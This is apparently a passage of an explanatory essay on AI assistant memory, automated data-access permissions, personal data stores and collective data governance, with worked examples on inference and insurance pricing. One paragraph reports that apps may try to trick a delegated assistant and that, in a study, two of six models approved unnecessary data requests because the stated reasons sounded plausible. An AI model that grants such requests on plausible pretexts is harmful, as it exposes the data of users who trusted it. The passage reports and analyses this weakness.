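In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested default settings for AI assistants' memory. They collected 179 cases from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some of these categories, such as negative self-image, are missing from the usual lists of sensitive data. Their program, FENCE, protects all 15 unless the user changes the setting. When FENCE detects a protected subject, it keeps the whole conversation out of memory, but the assistant can still use the conversation for its current answer.

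Fifteen people then tried FENCE and an ordinary assistant memory. With the ordinary memory, only three found the screen for managing it, while seven asked the chatbot to forget instead. Participants rated FENCE as easier to use and more trustworthy, and the largest improvement was in understanding what the system would remember. They rated mental effort at 3 on a nine-point scale with FENCE and 4 with the ordinary memory, a difference that could be chance in a group this small.

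FENCE's defaults also depend on a small model that makes mistakes. In a separate test, the model found 82% of the protected subjects in a set of messages, and about a third of its detections were wrong. Even a correct detection can remove too much. One participant pointed out that a single sensitive remark could exclude months of unrelated discussion in a long chat.

An assistant could instead judge each request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that predicts whether a user would share an item, based on that user's past choices and those of similar people. On data from 205 people, it was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% when it had no past choices to learn from. At 85% accuracy, about 36 of Alice's 240 decisions would go against her wishes. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the predictions the assistant was most confident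 about, so it could refer doubtful cases to her.

Matching a person's own choices isn't always desirable, because people approve many requests they have no reason to approve. Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short statement of each person's preferences, and its decisions matched that person's 70% of the time. They then showed people some of the model's decisions that differed from their own, along with its explanations. People accepted 60% of its decisions to refuse access they had allowed, but only 27% of its decisions to allow access they had refused. Some may have changed their minds only because the explanations were persuasive.

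Solove doubted that software could make these decisions, since they depend on context, and cited failures such as Do Not Track. The two experiments weaken his argument about context. Do Not Track is also a poor comparison because a store, unlike a browser signal, can withhold data.

The harder problem is that Alice now has to trust the assistant. Its maker may also want her data, and an app may try to trick it. Groschupp and colleagues assumed that no app would try, but two of the six models they tested still approved three of six unnecessary requests, partly because the reasons sounded plausible. Newer models would probably do better. Delegating still helps Alice, because independent experts can test one assistant much more thoroughly than she can examine 240 requests.

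### Other people in Alice's store

Alice's messages include what her friends wrote, and her photographs show people who never agreed to be in her store. Family health information is even harder to separate. If she records that her father has Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder, anyone who reads the entry learns that her brother was born with a 50% chance of having inherited it. Her store would let her share this without asking him. A participant in the FENCE study noticed that a category called "personal identifying" information encourages people to think only about their own details.

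A personal knowledge graph can partly solve this problem because it can record whom each fact describes. The store could withhold facts about other people by default or ask for their approval. But if everyone a fact concerns could veto sharing it, Alice's brother could stop her from telling her own doctor about their father's illness.

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, discusses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its social setting. Telling a doctor about a parent's disease is normal, but telling an insurer is not. A store could have defaults based on such norms. But someone has to decide what the norms are, and there is no obvious reason why it should be Alice alone.

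### People who shared nothing

Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about populations. They can apply what they learn to anyone with the same characteristics, including people who gave them no data. Individual rights cover a person's relationship with the company that collects their data, but not how that data affects other people.

Viljoen gives two versions of an example in which the police use software to recognise gang tattoos. In the first, the software learned from photographs of prisoners, including a man called Adam. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and this would also protect Ben, who has the same tattoo. In the second, Adam regrets his time in a gang and posts the photograph on a tattoo website, hoping it will help to identify other members. The company that makes the software buys the website. Adam agreed to share the photograph and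 approves of how the company uses it, but the police can still detain Ben because of it.

Adam's personal data store would work perfectly in the second version and do nothing for Ben. The same thing can happen with ordinary purchases. Suppose 10% of a shop's customers have diabetes. Volunteers share their diagnoses and purchases, which show that 60% of people with diabetes buy a certain mix of products, compared with 5% of other people. Bob has told the shop nothing about his health. If he buys that mix, the probability that he has diabetes rises from 10% to 57%:

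```
(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57
```

If Alice were one of thousands of volunteers, withdrawing her data would barely change this estimate. Differential privacy wouldn't protect Bob either, because it preserves the overall pattern.

Sharing data can also expose other people directly. About 270,000 people installed an app that also collected data about their Facebook friends. Through it, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained around 87 million profiles, more than 300 for each person who installed the app.

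Individual control still protects others when their interests match those of the person sharing, as in the prison example. Its defenders can also argue that Ben needs a law against detaining people because of a tattoo, which would protect him wherever the data came from. That is a good argument, but it accepts that individual permission can't settle the matter. Viljoen would have democratic institutions decide which uses of data serve the public, including uses that benefit people who contributed no data. If everyone with a rare disease kept their records private, future patients would lose research that depends on those records.

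### When refusing costs too much

Alice can refuse an employer's request for her data, but she may lose the job. Under the GDPR, an employee's consent to an employer's demands is rarely valid, and EU regulators presume that consent isn't free when a company makes a service conditional on data it doesn't need. Solove points out that companies can avoid such limits by designing a service so that the data appears necessary. In California, a business may charge people more for refusing to let it transfer their data, as long as the difference reasonably reflects the data's value.

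A personal data store could make this worse. Gathering five years of glucose readings used to be a lot of work, which gave insurers a reason not to ask. With a well-organised store, Alice could send them in seconds.

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Half will cost it $600 each this year and half will cost $1,400, but it can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $1,000. It then offers a $600 price to anyone whose data store shows good health, and the healthier half accept. The remaining customers cost $1,400 each, so the insurer raises their price to match. They pay $400 more without having shared anything, because the insurer can guess their health from their refusal.

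A store can limit some demands by releasing less data, but it can't help the customers who refused the insurer's offer. They need a law that stops the insurer from offering the discount or from using health data to set prices.

Solove also wants the law to rely less on individual choice, but he would not ban all such deals, because some people want to exchange data for a discount. He would have the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving the company only a weak and limited licence. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. If Alice reluctantly gave a lender her bank records, the lender could use them to decide on the loan but would probably break these duties by selling them.

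Paying people for data creates a similar inequality. A payment of $10 a month is 1% of a $1,000 monthly income but 0.1% of a $10,000 one, so the poorest people have the strongest reason to sell. Buyers would then learn most about poor people, including those who refused to sell, since models can infer facts about them from their neighbours' data. Banning payment would take money from people who need it. People could instead negotiate together.

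### Deciding as a group

A lender can easily do without Alice's data, but would find it much harder to do without the data of 100,000 people. A group can also pay experts to examine requests. People can organise such a group in several ways, and personal data stores would change each of them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What personal stores add | What personal stores take away |
|---|---|---|---|
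| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to act for the people the data describes | People can leave and keep their own copy | Bargaining power, if people can also sell separately |
| Data cooperative | Members, who own the organisation and vote | A member can keep data out of a project they dislike | Complete data, if many members do this |
| Community-governed graph | A community that agrees on shared rules | Contributors keep their original records | A single up-to-date record, if changes in a store don't reach the shared graph |

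UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers under one shared arrangement. They were 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010. Each gave broad consent to health research, and the charity decides which researchers get access. It is closer to a data trust than to a cooperative because the volunteers don't vote on projects.

Researchers have published thousands of papers using the data. In one of them, a team led from the University of Oxford compared two brain scans from each of 785 volunteers, 401 of whom had caught Covid between the scans. On average, those 401 had lost more tissue in areas linked to smell than the other 384. The team could make this comparison because the volunteers had agreed to scans for health research before anyone knew about Covid. If the volunteers had needed to approve every project, some would have ignored the requests and left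 gaps in the data.

UK Biobank's volunteers can withdraw from all future research, but not from individual projects. In 2023, the Observer newspaper reported that the charity had shared data with insurance companies, despite earlier assurances that insurers would not have access. The charity replied that those assurances applied only to data that identified individuals. With a personal data store, a volunteer could have refused the insurers and continued to support other research.

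People who volunteer their data aren't a representative sample. UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people, and the roughly 5.5% who joined were healthier and lived in less deprived areas than the general population. Unpaid donation may therefore leave out the poorest people, while payment may attract them more than anyone else.

MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, combines personal accounts with collective ownership. Members vote on how to run the cooperative, and account holders choose which studies can use their records. UK Biobank's volunteers lack that choice, but MIDATA's account holders have to make a new decision for each study.
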